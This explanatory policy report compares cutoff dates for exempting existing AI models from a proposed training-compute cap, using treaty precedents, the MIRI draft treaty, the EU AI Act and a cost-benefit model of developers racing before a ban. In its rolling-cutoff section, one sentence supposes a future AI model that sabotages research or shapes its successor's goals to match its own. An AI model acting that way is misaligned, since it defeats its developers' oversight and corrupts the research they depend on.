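# Announcement-date versus entry-into-force cutoffs for grandfathering AI models

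## What does grandfathering an AI model mean, and which dates could be the cutoff?

Grandfathering means letting something that existed before a cutoff date continue under a rule that forbids new cases. For example, a council that bans new petrol stations on a street may let the old one stay open. In AI policy, the word refers to models that developers trained before a legal limit on training took effect, and that no one could legally train afterwards. The cutoff could be the day governments announce the limit, the day they sign it, the day it becomes legally binding, or a day in between. Years can separate the earliest of these dates from the latest. A developer who finishes a very large model during those years keeps it under a late cutoff but may lose it under an early one. A late cutoff could therefore reward front-running, which is acting before an expected rule's cutoff to escape the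 rule.

### What a compute cap limits

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour, by running a vast amount of arithmetic over data. Compute is the processing power this takes. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the total compute used in training as a key determinant of what a large model can do, which is why people who want to limit AI often propose limiting compute.

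Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that 16 Nvidia H100 chips need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, the same chips would need almost two years for 10^24 FLOP and almost two centuries for 10^26.

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total computation that anyone may use to train one AI model, and an above-cap model is one whose training used more. The proposed strict caps that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) collected in *How to Catch a GPU* range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A lower cap makes grandfathering matter more, because more existing models exceed it. Scher and colleagues, who propose 10^24 FLOP, counted between 50 and 100 existing models above that cap in mid-2025, including the Chinese model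 DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. If the cap were 10^26, far fewer models would exceed it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

A cap of this kind slows AI progress without stopping it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, a grandfathered model trained with 10^25 FLOP would lose its lead over models trained under a 10^24 cap in roughly two years. But their draft would also restrict the research behind those gains. The better those restrictions worked, the longer a grandfathered model would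 stay ahead of anything its owner's rivals could lawfully build.

### Why the text has to deal with existing models

If a treaty does not mention existing models, their legal status depends on what it bans. A ban only on training leaves existing models above the cap legal, while a ban on holding or running such models makes them all illegal at once unless the drafters write an exemption.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warship displacement and obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. Scher and colleagues cite this precedent but chose a softer rule for AI. Many of the existing models above the cap have openly released weights (the files that hold a model's parameters), so people can download and run them, and they concede in the draft's commentary that nobody could feasibly prevent this. The draft therefore grandfathers the use of old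 models but forbids further training of them beyond 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main limit.

### The stages of a treaty

The announcement date, for the purposes of a cutoff, is the day the content of a planned rule officially becomes public. For a treaty to pace AI development, that has not happened yet. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international pacing effort (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Their letter requested tools, and no government signed it. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be unattainable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

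Next, governments open talks. Nothing is binding yet and the terms can still change, which is a problem for an early cutoff. Suppose two governments announce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but negotiators later agree on 10^25. A developer who trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the meantime stayed under the announced cap but now owns a model above the final one.

Adoption fixes the form and content of a treaty's text. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the negotiating states adopt it by consent, by a resolution of an international organisation, or by a two-thirds vote at a special conference. Adoption doesn't bind any state, but from then on everyone can read the actual number in the text.

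Signature comes next. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister, or anyone with formal written authority from one of them, can sign for a country. Most multilateral treaties use what the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) calls simple signature, meaning signature subject to later ratification. A state that signs this way takes on no positive duties under the treaty, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

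Ratification is the step at which a state consents to be bound by a treaty, but people often use the word for two different acts. A parliament may approve the treaty under national law. To ratify it internationally, the government must also deposit a signed instrument with the treaty's depositary, frequently the UN Secretary-General. According to the United Nations handbook, there is generally no time limit for ratifying after signature.

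Entry into force is the day the treaty becomes legally binding, and the treaty normally sets the conditions for it. Common conditions are a set number of ratifications, ratification by named states, or a waiting period after either. A state that joins later is bound from its own later date. Some treaties also allow provisional application, under which states start following the rules before entry into force, though a state can usually end this unilaterally.

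The last date is the application date, when particular duties in a binding treaty begin to apply. Scher and colleagues, for example, give states 120 days after entry into force to move their large clusters of AI chips into declared facilities and hand over a register of them.

### How long the stages took in two treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows the lag between adoption and entry into force in a treaty with many members. The Conference on Disarmament adopted the text in Geneva on 3 September 1992, and it opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, according to the OPCW (2018), the organisation that administers the convention. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, more than four years after the first signatures. Hungary triggered entry into force by depositing the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, as Herby (1997) recorded in *Chemical Weapons Convention enters into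 force*. That started a 180-day wait, so the exact date was known about six months in advance.

Even then, states were not all bound from the same date. The United States and China deposited their ratifications on 25 April 1997, four days before the deadline, and were bound from 29 April. Russia deposited on 5 November and was bound from 5 December. If this had been a compute cap whose cutoff was the date it entered into force for each state, developers in Russia would have had seven months longer than developers in the United States.

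START I, the first treaty to require cuts in American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, involved far fewer parties but still took about twelve and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates the start of negotiations to May 1982, when President Reagan proposed reductions. The two countries signed on 31 July 1991. Five months later the Soviet Union dissolved, leaving strategic weapons in four successor states that all had to join the treaty. It entered into force on 5 December 1994, and the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* gives the deadline for completing the reductions as 5 December 2001, seven years later.

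Ratification explains much of the delay after 1991. Kazakhstan's parliament approved START I in July 1992 and the US Senate did so in October, according to the Federation of American Scientists' chronology (1995). Russia's legislature approved it that November, on condition that the other three successor states first met their commitments, including joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine's parliament attached conditions in November 1993 that blocked entry into force, and dropped them in February 1994. Ukraine joined the non-proliferation treaty on the day START I entered into force. Under an entry-into-force cutoff, the slowest party whose action is required sets the date for everyone. Such a cutoff would work even worse for START II, which the United States and Russia signed in January 1993 but which never entered into force.

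### An invented timetable for an AI cap

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a group of governments publishes a plan to cap AI training at 10^25 FLOP, and the cap does not change during negotiations. The treaty enters into force six months after the fortieth ratification, and its ban on models above the cap applies four months later. The dates and the seven models below are invented, and each model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

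| Step | Invented date | Above-cap model finished before the next step | Cutoffs that would spare the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any proposal | | Model A, January 2027 | Any of the seven |
| Public proposal (announcement date) | 1 March 2027 | Model B, June 2027 | Opening of talks or later |
| Opening of talks | 1 September 2027 | Model C, January 2028 | Adoption or later |
| Adoption of the text | 1 June 2028 | Model D, August 2028 | Signature or later |
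| Signature | 1 October 2028 | Model E, June 2029 | Ratification or later |
| Ratification (fortieth deposit) | 1 April 2030 | Model F, July 2030 | Entry into force or application date |
| Entry into force | 1 October 2030 | Model G, December 2030 | Application date only |
| Application date | 1 February 2031 | | |

A cutoff at the announcement exempts only Model A, while a cutoff at entry into force exempts six of the seven models. The two dates are 43 months apart, and 24 of those months fall between signature and entry into force, which is a short lag by historical standards. If the cap were signed on the same date but took as long to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, it would enter into force in January 2033. With START I's lag, it would do so in February 2032.

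"Ratification" in the table means the fortieth deposit, but drafters could instead use each state's own deposit. If one country ratified in March 2029 and another in April 2030, a developer in the first would lose Model E, while a developer in the second would keep an identical model. The table also gives each model a single finishing date, but a training run might begin before a cutoff and end after it, and a developer might keep training Model A in 2029 until it was effectively a different model. Scher and colleagues' limit on further training is one way to address such continued training.

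### Punishing past training and refusing an exemption

An early cutoff seems like a retroactive law. No binding rule forbade training Model E when its developer finished it in June 2029, so it is natural to object that a treaty that entered into force sixteen months later should not hold the training against the developer.

A government could write either of two rules. The first would fine developers for having trained an above-cap model at any time after 1 March 2027, which would punish conduct that was lawful when it happened. The second would forbid anyone to hold or run an above-cap model from 1 February 2031, with an exemption for models trained by 1 March 2027. An early cutoff needs only the second rule. Under that rule, the developer of Model E commits no offence by training it in 2029 and can sell access to it for a year and a half. The developer breaks the law only if they still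 have the model in February 2031, and by then they have had a binding text for four months and a public one for nearly four years.

Disarmament treaties already work this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to destroy all their chemical weapons and prohibits stockpiling, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*. A member state that now holds a shell filled in 1985 must destroy it, whether or not filling it was lawful at the time.

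The distinction changes what a developer can fairly complain about. Under the second rule, the developer can complain about losing an investment made after a public warning, but not about being punished for something that was legal. Someone who spent a fortune on Model E still loses most of its value under either rule, and will probably call both retroactive. Whether treaty law permits an early cutoff is a separate question from whether the cutoff punishes anyone.

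Refusing to exempt a model has an effect only if a general ban would otherwise cover it. Scher and colleagues' draft bans large training runs but does not restrict the use of existing models, so Model E would break none of its rules, and moving the cutoff back to March 2027 would not make the model illegal to run. To cover Model E without punishing the past training, a treaty has to regulate possession or use. Scher and colleagues are wary of going that far because controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training them. Inspectors could perhaps enforce such a rule against a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but an earlier cutoff would change little in practice for a model whose weights are already available to download.

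## Which cutoff dates do existing AI laws and treaty drafts use?

No government has yet enacted a compute cap, so the only cutoffs for models above a cap are in researchers' drafts. Existing AI laws have milder cutoffs, which determine when a model must meet safety or transparency duties, and missing one doesn't require anyone to give up a model. Both the drafts and the laws usually use a late date, either the day the text becomes binding or the day its duties start.

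### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses its entry into force as the cutoff, which it sets in its definition of post-training rather than in an article on existing models. Developers usually pre-train a model on very large datasets so that it learns general patterns, then post-train it for particular tasks. The draft limits any post-training run to 10^23 FLOP, and it counts all training of "an AI created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training. Otherwise, the owner of an old model could resume its pre-training and use the 10^24 FLOP allowed for a new one.

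The oversight required for further training of an old model depends on the size of the run. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. For runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, the state must report the run in advance with all its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the training site. Runs above 10^23 FLOP are illegal unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception for a use such as medical technology. The largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility, 16 H100 chips, would need about ten weeks to reach 10^23 FLOP.

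These limits apply to each run, and no article requires successive runs to be added together. A developer could therefore train an old model with almost 10^24 FLOP of additional compute, without anyone's approval, by doing a hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each, unless the technical body decided to treat them as one run. A final text would need a cumulative limit to prevent this.

A cutoff at entry into force would also need a date, and the draft doesn't provide one. Three articles refer to the draft's entry into force: the definition of post-training, the 120-day deadline for registering chips, and the article that schedules a review conference three years later. None of the fifteen articles defines the term, and the draft has no provision on signature or ratification and does not say how many states must join first. The gap is understandable, because Scher and colleagues present the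 text as an illustration and leave many details to later annexes. But negotiators could complete the draft so that it binds on the day the United States and China sign, or they could require forty ratifications and a six-month wait, which would give developers years longer to train above-cap models.

The draft also doesn't define "created", so it is unclear whether a model still in training on the day the treaty takes effect counts. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^25 FLOP and has completed 4 × 10^24. Under the draft, a state that discovers a run above the limit must halt it, and the run may resume only if the technical body agrees. But the developer already has a saved copy of the parameters, trained with four times the permitted computation, and nothing in the draft stops anyone from running it. The definition could matter more for a small developer. Someone who has used 2 × 10^23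 FLOP of a planned 8 × 10^23 may finish the run if the model doesn't yet count as created, but if it does, any single further run is limited to 10^23 FLOP.

The draft leaves old models in use partly because many are already free to download, and partly because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence just by running. It adds that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Such automation has come closer. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI as starting to take on more of the research into algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. This weakens the case for leaving every old model alone, especially under a late cutoff, which would exempt the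 newest models.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a staged path to such a treaty. The United States and China would first notify each other of major training runs, then negotiate the ban, and only then put it into effect. Nothing in the sketch limits training during the first two stages, but the notices might give inspectors a record of when each large model was trained. Any cutoff based on training would need that record.

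### Other proposed caps

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a model treaty whose main provision bans developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Such a ban doesn't apply to finished models, so the date it takes effect is the cutoff by default.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight later proposals, four of which name a cap. They list 10^24 for MIRI's proposal, 10^25 for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, and 10^27 for both Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others. The comparison covers controls on chips and data centres, so it has no category for existing models, but the thresholds affect which models a grandfathering clause would have to cover.

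Both of the 10^27 proposals would require a licence from 10^25 FLOP upwards. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP before either took effect would be well under the ban threshold and need no exemption, but the drafters would still have to decide whether its owner must apply for a licence, and by when. *A Narrow Path* also requires a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities. For old models this is stricter than MIRI's rule in one respect, since a modification that takes little computation can greatly increase capabilities.

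The same two proposals also limit processing speed. *A Narrow Path* sets the limit at 10^19 FLOP per second, equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10^20, or roughly 100,000 chips. If such a limit covers running a model as well as training one, it restricts old models whatever the cutoff date.

Koopmanschap and Barten record no separate limit on post-training in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. If negotiators adopted that paper's 10^25 FLOP cap and exempted existing models, they would have to say whether computation from before the treaty counts towards the cap. If it doesn't, the owner of an exempt model could train it further with almost another 10^25 FLOP.

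### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has the clearest cutoff in current law. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, started to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111, providers that placed a model on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while providers of later models must comply from the start. Older models therefore get two extra years but no permanent exemption.

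The cutoff depends on when the provider first offered the model in the EU, not when it trained the model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and so missed the cutoff for the two-year period by five days, although it must have trained the model earlier. A regulator can check a release date in a newspaper but would need the company's internal records to check a training date.

For a compute cap, however, a market test would leave a large gap, because a laboratory can train an above-cap model and use it only for its own research. If the treaty exempted only models already on the market, that laboratory would lose its model, while a competitor that had rushed to release an identical one would keep it. To treat the two alike, drafters would have to use the date of training, which is harder to verify.

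Article 111 has a more generous rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system that a company placed on the market before the high-risk duties began to apply is exempt from the Act unless the company later changes its design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but for other systems the exemption has no end date.

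The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The European Commission's proposal for the change tied the exemption for systems already on the market to the new application dates, so the cutoff moved too. A hiring system that came onto the market in early 2027 would have missed the exemption under the original timetable but qualifies under the new one. An application-date cutoff in a compute treaty would carry the same risk. If governments postponed the duties because inspectors weren't ready, they would also exempt more models, perhaps without meaning to.

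### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no grandfathering date, and there is little need for one because the law doesn't ban any models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model of this size or a substantially modified version of an old one, so models deployed before 2026 don't require a report unless their developers substantially modify them. The law still covers the developers of these older models, because a company counts as a frontier developer if it has ever trained a model of this size, even before the law existed.

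New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and likewise sets no date by which a model must have been trained. Both laws regulate what companies do from a certain day onwards. Drafters could use them as a template for the duties of old models' owners, but not for deciding which models above the cap may be kept.

### A cutoff that moves

Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, suggested a rolling cutoff, with a best guess of nine months. AI companies could use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training at least that long ago. On 1 December 2027, for example, they could use models finished by 1 March 2027. The rule covers only research, so companies could sell access to newer models in the meantime.

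The purpose is to lengthen the period in which AI speeds up its own development. This would also delay when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals to match its own. Under this rule, a developer's permanent exemption doesn't depend on whether it finishes a day before or after a deadline, and a developer that finishes a month late loses a month of use.

The nine-month rule cannot replace a fixed cutoff under a cap. Lifland and colleagues designed it for a world in which companies keep training larger models at a slower pace. If a treaty stopped all above-cap training, every existing model would be at least nine months old within nine months, and the rule would no longer exclude anything. It could still be useful in the first months of a treaty, while governments are setting up inspections and would prefer that the newest models not be used for research.

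Verification would require knowing which model a company used for which task. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all its computing work, including the chip time each job takes. They discuss using the system to check delays of this kind. An auditor could compare the model listed for a research job with the date that model finished training. They concede that the basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent.

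A model's finishing date may be unclear. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov argues that OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep pre-training models they have already built, and guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is a longer-trained version of Fable 5.0. If that is right, a regulator would have to decide whether the nine months start again with each update. Starting again would be safer and would stop a company from passing off a much-improved model as an old one. MIRI's draft avoids part of this difficulty by limiting the size of the update instead of dating it.

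### How the level of the cap changes what the date decides

The table below shows roughly how many models exceed each threshold. The figures come from different dates and sources. The 10^26 row uses the threshold at which California imposes duties, because none of the four proposals sets its cap there.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source of the threshold | Models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 |
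| 10^25 | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | About 30 in 2025 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | At most a minority of the Claude models released in 2026 |
| 10^27 | *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* | Probably no released Claude model |

The 10^25 estimate comes from MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, which names GPT-4 as the first such model. The 10^26 entry follows from Kaplan's figures for Anthropic, which include post-training, according to backslashN. The last entry is an inference from Nesov's guesses, which put Fable 5.0 at perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

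These totals can mislead, because the choice of date matters only for models that cross the threshold after the announcement. If about 30 models had passed 10^25 by mid-2025, the average was roughly one a month, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023. At that rate, more than 40 others would pass 10^25 in the 43 months between announcement and entry into force in the invented timetable.

With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, far fewer models would be above the cap, but the cutoff date could matter just as much. If no model is above the cap on the day of the announcement, an announcement-date cutoff exempts nothing, and the treaty would need no grandfathering clause. A later cutoff would exempt only models finished after the public warning, and these would be among the most powerful in the world. The first model above the cap might come soon. Nesov guesses that a training run that Anthropic has delayed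 until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to lower thresholds. The company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for regulating large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. He expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic was discussing a threshold for regulation, not a ban. But if negotiators lowered a cap for the same reason, more existing models would need an exemption, and more would exceed the cap while the treaty was pending.

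The level of the cap also affects how long an exemption is useful. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, an exempt model keeps its lead for about log₃(*M*/*C*) years, where *M* is the computation used to train it and *C* is the cap. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would keep its lead for about one year under a cap of 10^26, three years under 10^25 and five years under 10^24. The lead under a cap of 10^26 may already be gone. Nesov estimates that training methods developed since Fable 5.0 cut the computation needed by about a factor of three, so a developer using them could match Fable 5.0 with around 10^26 FLOP.

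## How does the cutoff date change the incentive to train early?

A developer that speeds up a training run to beat a cutoff pays more now for the chance to own a model that its rivals can no longer lawfully build. A simple inequality shows how much the choice of cutoff affects that chance, and when the date stops mattering.

### A bet on being exempt

Suppose governments have published a plan for a compute cap, and a developer could finish an above-cap model sooner than it had intended. Hurrying pays if

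*s* × *q* × *V* × *L* > *C*

Here *q* is the chance that governments adopt the cap, and *s* is the chance that they then exempt a model finished now. *V* is how much more the developer would earn each month from the exempt model than from the best model trained under the cap. *L* is the number of months the exempt model stays ahead of models trained under the cap. *C* is the extra cost of hurrying, such as renting chips at short notice or postponing another product.

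The cap itself creates much of *V*, because without it, rivals would soon train models just as large. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, points out that a manufacturer that would otherwise lose from a ban can gain from it if grandfathered, because the ban keeps new competitors out. An exempt developer could likewise end up better off than if there were no cap.

### How long an exempt model stays ahead

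Under a cap, rivals can catch up only by getting more out of the same amount of computation. Let *M* be the computation used to train the exempt model, *K* the cap, and *R* the ratio *M*/*K*. Suppose better algorithms and data divide the computation needed for a given capability by *g* every year. After *t* years, a rival needs only *M*/*g*ᵗ to match the exempt model. It can do so lawfully once that figure has fallen to *K*, which happens when *g*ᵗ = *R*. Solving for *t* and converting to months gives

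*L* = 12 × ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

This extends the earlier formula for the lead from threefold progress to any rate of progress. Because the lead grows logarithmically, a model trained with a hundred times the capped amount stays ahead only twice as long as one trained with ten times the capped amount.

The value of *g* is hard to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computation alone, since the models within a family share the same training recipe. It attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. But the first two families imply a four- or fivefold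 gain, and the third implies twentyfold. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

With *R* = 10 and *g* = 6, the lead lasts about 15 months. Models that exceed a cap by less would lose their lead sooner. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about four times their proposed cap and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about five times, so their leads would last nine to eleven months at the same rate of progress.

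### An illustrative developer

All the figures in this example except *g* are invented. The cap has a 30 percent chance of adoption, the model would earn an extra $0.5 billion a month, and hurrying costs $1 billion. The model uses ten times as much computation as the cap allows, and the ban would start soon after the developer finishes the model.

If the cutoff is so late that the model is certain to be exempt (*s* = 1), the expected gain is 0.3 × $0.5 billion × 15.4, or about $2.3 billion, and the developer hurries. If governments instead announce an early cutoff and the developer sees only a 20 percent chance that they will relent (*s* = 0.2), the expected gain falls to about $0.46 billion. This is less than the cost, so the developer does not hurry. The developer breaks even when *s* is about 0.43.

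An early cutoff can therefore work even if developers have some doubt about it. Saying nothing about the cutoff is riskier, because a developer that thinks it has an even chance of exemption would hurry to train, and would already have the model by the time negotiators settled on an early date. Governments also need a record of keeping to such dates. Kaplow argues that if a government regularly promises one policy and delivers another, people will learn to expect what it delivers. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, which also moved the exemption date, and that sort of precedent would raise a developer's estimate of *s*.

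These results are sensitive to the invented numbers. If the model's extra earnings fell steadily to zero over the 15 months instead of staying level, the expected gain when the exemption is certain would halve to about $1.2 billion. The break-even value of *s* would then be about 0.86, and even a vague threat of an early cutoff might be enough to deter early training.

The rate of algorithmic progress matters at least as much. The table keeps the rest of the example the same and varies only *g*.

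| Yearly gain *g* | Lead | Expected gain if exemption is certain | Break-even *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (top of the range in Ho and colleagues) | 7 months | $1.1 billion | 0.94 |
| 6 (their central estimate) | 15 months | $2.3 billion | 0.43 |
| 3 (the rate used earlier) | 25 months | $3.8 billion | 0.27 |
| 1.5 (invented, with research restricted) | 68 months | $10.2 billion | 0.10 |
| 1.2 (invented, with research tightly restricted) | 152 months | $22.7 billion | 0.04 |

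The last two rows show how much the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose could slow rivals' efforts to catch up. If the restrictions cut *g* to 1.5, the lead would last more than five years, and even a one-in-ten chance of exemption would make rushing to train worthwhile. A treaty that strictly limits research therefore has to be much firmer about its cutoff than one that only caps training.

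Governments could slow this progress without banning any research topic. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If governments cut research compute to a tenth and labour stayed the same, progress would run at about 35 percent of its former pace. The 15-month lead would grow to about 43 months.

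Even without such limits, the lead might last longer than the formula suggests. Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithmic gains don't depend on the size of the training run, because they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations do little for small runs and much more for large ones. Developers confined to small runs would then gain less from each year's algorithmic progress than frontier developers. On the other hand, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. If faster algorithmic progress is part of the reason, *g* has risen and leads have become shorter.

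The formula also applies only to limits on computation. Kaplan says that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A better algorithm would not help a rival lawfully match an exempt model's loss, because the limit applies to the loss itself. Rivals could still improve their models through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and does not affect the measure. Without such improvements, the exempt model would stay ahead until the companies raised the limit.

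### Whether the run can finish in time

A developer that would gain from an exemption still has to finish before the cutoff. According to figures Finke cites from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier buildout took about four months.

A developer that already has the chips needs much less time. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 16 weeks, and 100,000 chips could do it in about 11 days. Experiments, data preparation and post-training would take additional time, but a large company could still fit a run into a gap between two treaty stages.

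If the cutoff is the announcement date, a developer that first hears of the plan that day has no time to train a model before it and can only hope that governments relent.

A signature cutoff allows far more early training. In the invented timetable, signature comes 19 months after the announcement, long enough to build a gigawatt data centre in 12 months and train in it for seven. A cautious developer might wait for adoption, when the text fixes the exact cap. That would leave four months before signature, which is enough for a run on existing chips, but even the fastest buildout on record would take all four months and leave no time to train.

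A ratification cutoff comes another 18 months later. That would give a developer time to wait for signature before building a data centre and training a model in it, so it would spend nothing on construction while the talks could still fail. But it would not know exactly when the fortieth state would ratify, so it would have a reason to finish with some time to spare. A cutoff at entry into force removes that uncertainty, because everyone knows the date about six months ahead, once the last required state has ratified. At that point *q* is close to 1. In the example, a model finished just before the ban would then bring in about $7.7 billion for an extra cost of $1 billion.

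The size of the rush also depends on how long before the ban the developer finishes the model. The model's lead begins to shrink as soon as it is finished, but the exemption has no value until the ban applies. If the developer finishes the model *D* months before then, *L* − *D* should replace *L* in the inequality. With *q* at 0.3 and exemption certain, hurrying is worthwhile only if *D* is less than about nine months. With adoption certain, the limit is about 13 months. Under an entry-into-force cutoff, the rush would therefore come mostly in the last year before the ban applies, when developers would train the largest models they could with the newest methods.

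An earlier cutoff gives developers less reason to rush. In the invented timetable, the treaty enters into force 24 months after signature and 43 months after the announcement. If *g* is 6, a model finished at signature would need more than 36 times the capped amount of computation to still be ahead when the treaty takes effect, and one finished at the announcement would need more than 600 times. If *g* is 3, the figures are 9 and about 50. So after slow negotiations, an announcement-date cutoff would mostly exempt models that anyone could lawfully match. Exempting them would therefore concede little, and developers would have hardly any reason to race.

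### When developers see the announcement coming

An announcement-date cutoff works best if it surprises developers, but governments may not be able to keep it secret. Officials consult companies, drafts leak, and leaders schedule summits months ahead. Kaplow argues more generally that legal change is never instantaneous, so the probability of a reform rises before the reform arrives. If developers expect an announcement next month to set the cutoff, they will rush to train models in the weeks before it.

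A developer acting that early takes a bigger risk that there will be no cap, because governments have not yet published a plan. But if there is a cap, the developer can be nearly certain of the exemption. In the example, with the ban starting soon afterwards, hurrying would be worthwhile if *q* were above about 13 percent. A few weeks is too short to build anything, so only companies that already had very large clusters could take part. They would probably move chips from other work to a run already under way.

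This matters more the sooner the ban follows the announcement. If the ban started six months later, *q* would have to be above about 21 percent. If it started 16 months later, the model in the example would already have lost its lead. An expected announcement is therefore most dangerous when a few governments can act quickly, for instance through an agreement between the United States and China that needed no other ratifications. It is also dangerous if research restrictions begin well before the ban, because they would preserve the lead until then.

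A predictable expiry date creates a similar problem because it also lets companies plan around the rule. According to Finke, if developers are confident that governments will let a fixed-term limit expire, they can use the months before expiry to prepare for larger runs.

### What the inequality leaves out

The largest omission is ordinary competition, which already gives AI companies strong reasons to train quickly. A developer that would have trained the same model on the same schedule without a treaty has a *C* of zero, so a late cutoff gives it an exemption but doesn't change its behaviour. If most developers are in this position, moving the cutoff earlier would reduce the number of exempt models without preventing much training. Earlier sales also offset some of the cost of hurrying, even if governments never adopt the cap.

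The inequality also leaves out the effect of other developers. If ten companies own exempt models, they compete with one another and *V* falls. But governments may find it harder to take models away from ten companies than from one, particularly if hospitals and banks depend on them, so *s* could rise. A developer that expects its rivals to hurry might therefore hurry too, believing that negotiators will give way.

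Finally, *C* includes only the developer's own costs. A company that skips safety tests to meet a deadline saves itself time but puts other people at risk, so hurrying can benefit the company even when the total cost to society is far greater than the gain.

### Exemptions and the incentive to prepare

An expected exemption changes what developers build as well as how fast they train it. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about government action is in many ways like any other business uncertainty, and that markets generally handle it more efficiently than government relief does. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, summarises one of the central points, which is that relief weakens the incentive to anticipate a desirable change in the law.

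Kaplow's later paper illustrates this with floods. If the government compensates owners for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits in dry years and pass on the losses in wet ones. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects relief from a ban invests too much in a product that may turn out to be harmful. A developer that expects an exemption can ignore the risk of a cap, or even profit from it, when deciding whether to pay for an above-cap run. Without that expectation, it has to weigh the risk and may put more money into smaller, more efficient models that would stay legal.

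He also ranks delaying a ban on a harmful product as worse than grandfathering, and grandfathering as worse than paying compensation, when each gives the same amount of relief. Compensation at least ends the harmful production. A delay lets new investors in, and they may rush to build before the effective date, especially if the law will grandfather whatever they build by then. An exemption with an entry-into-force cutoff combines delay and grandfathering.

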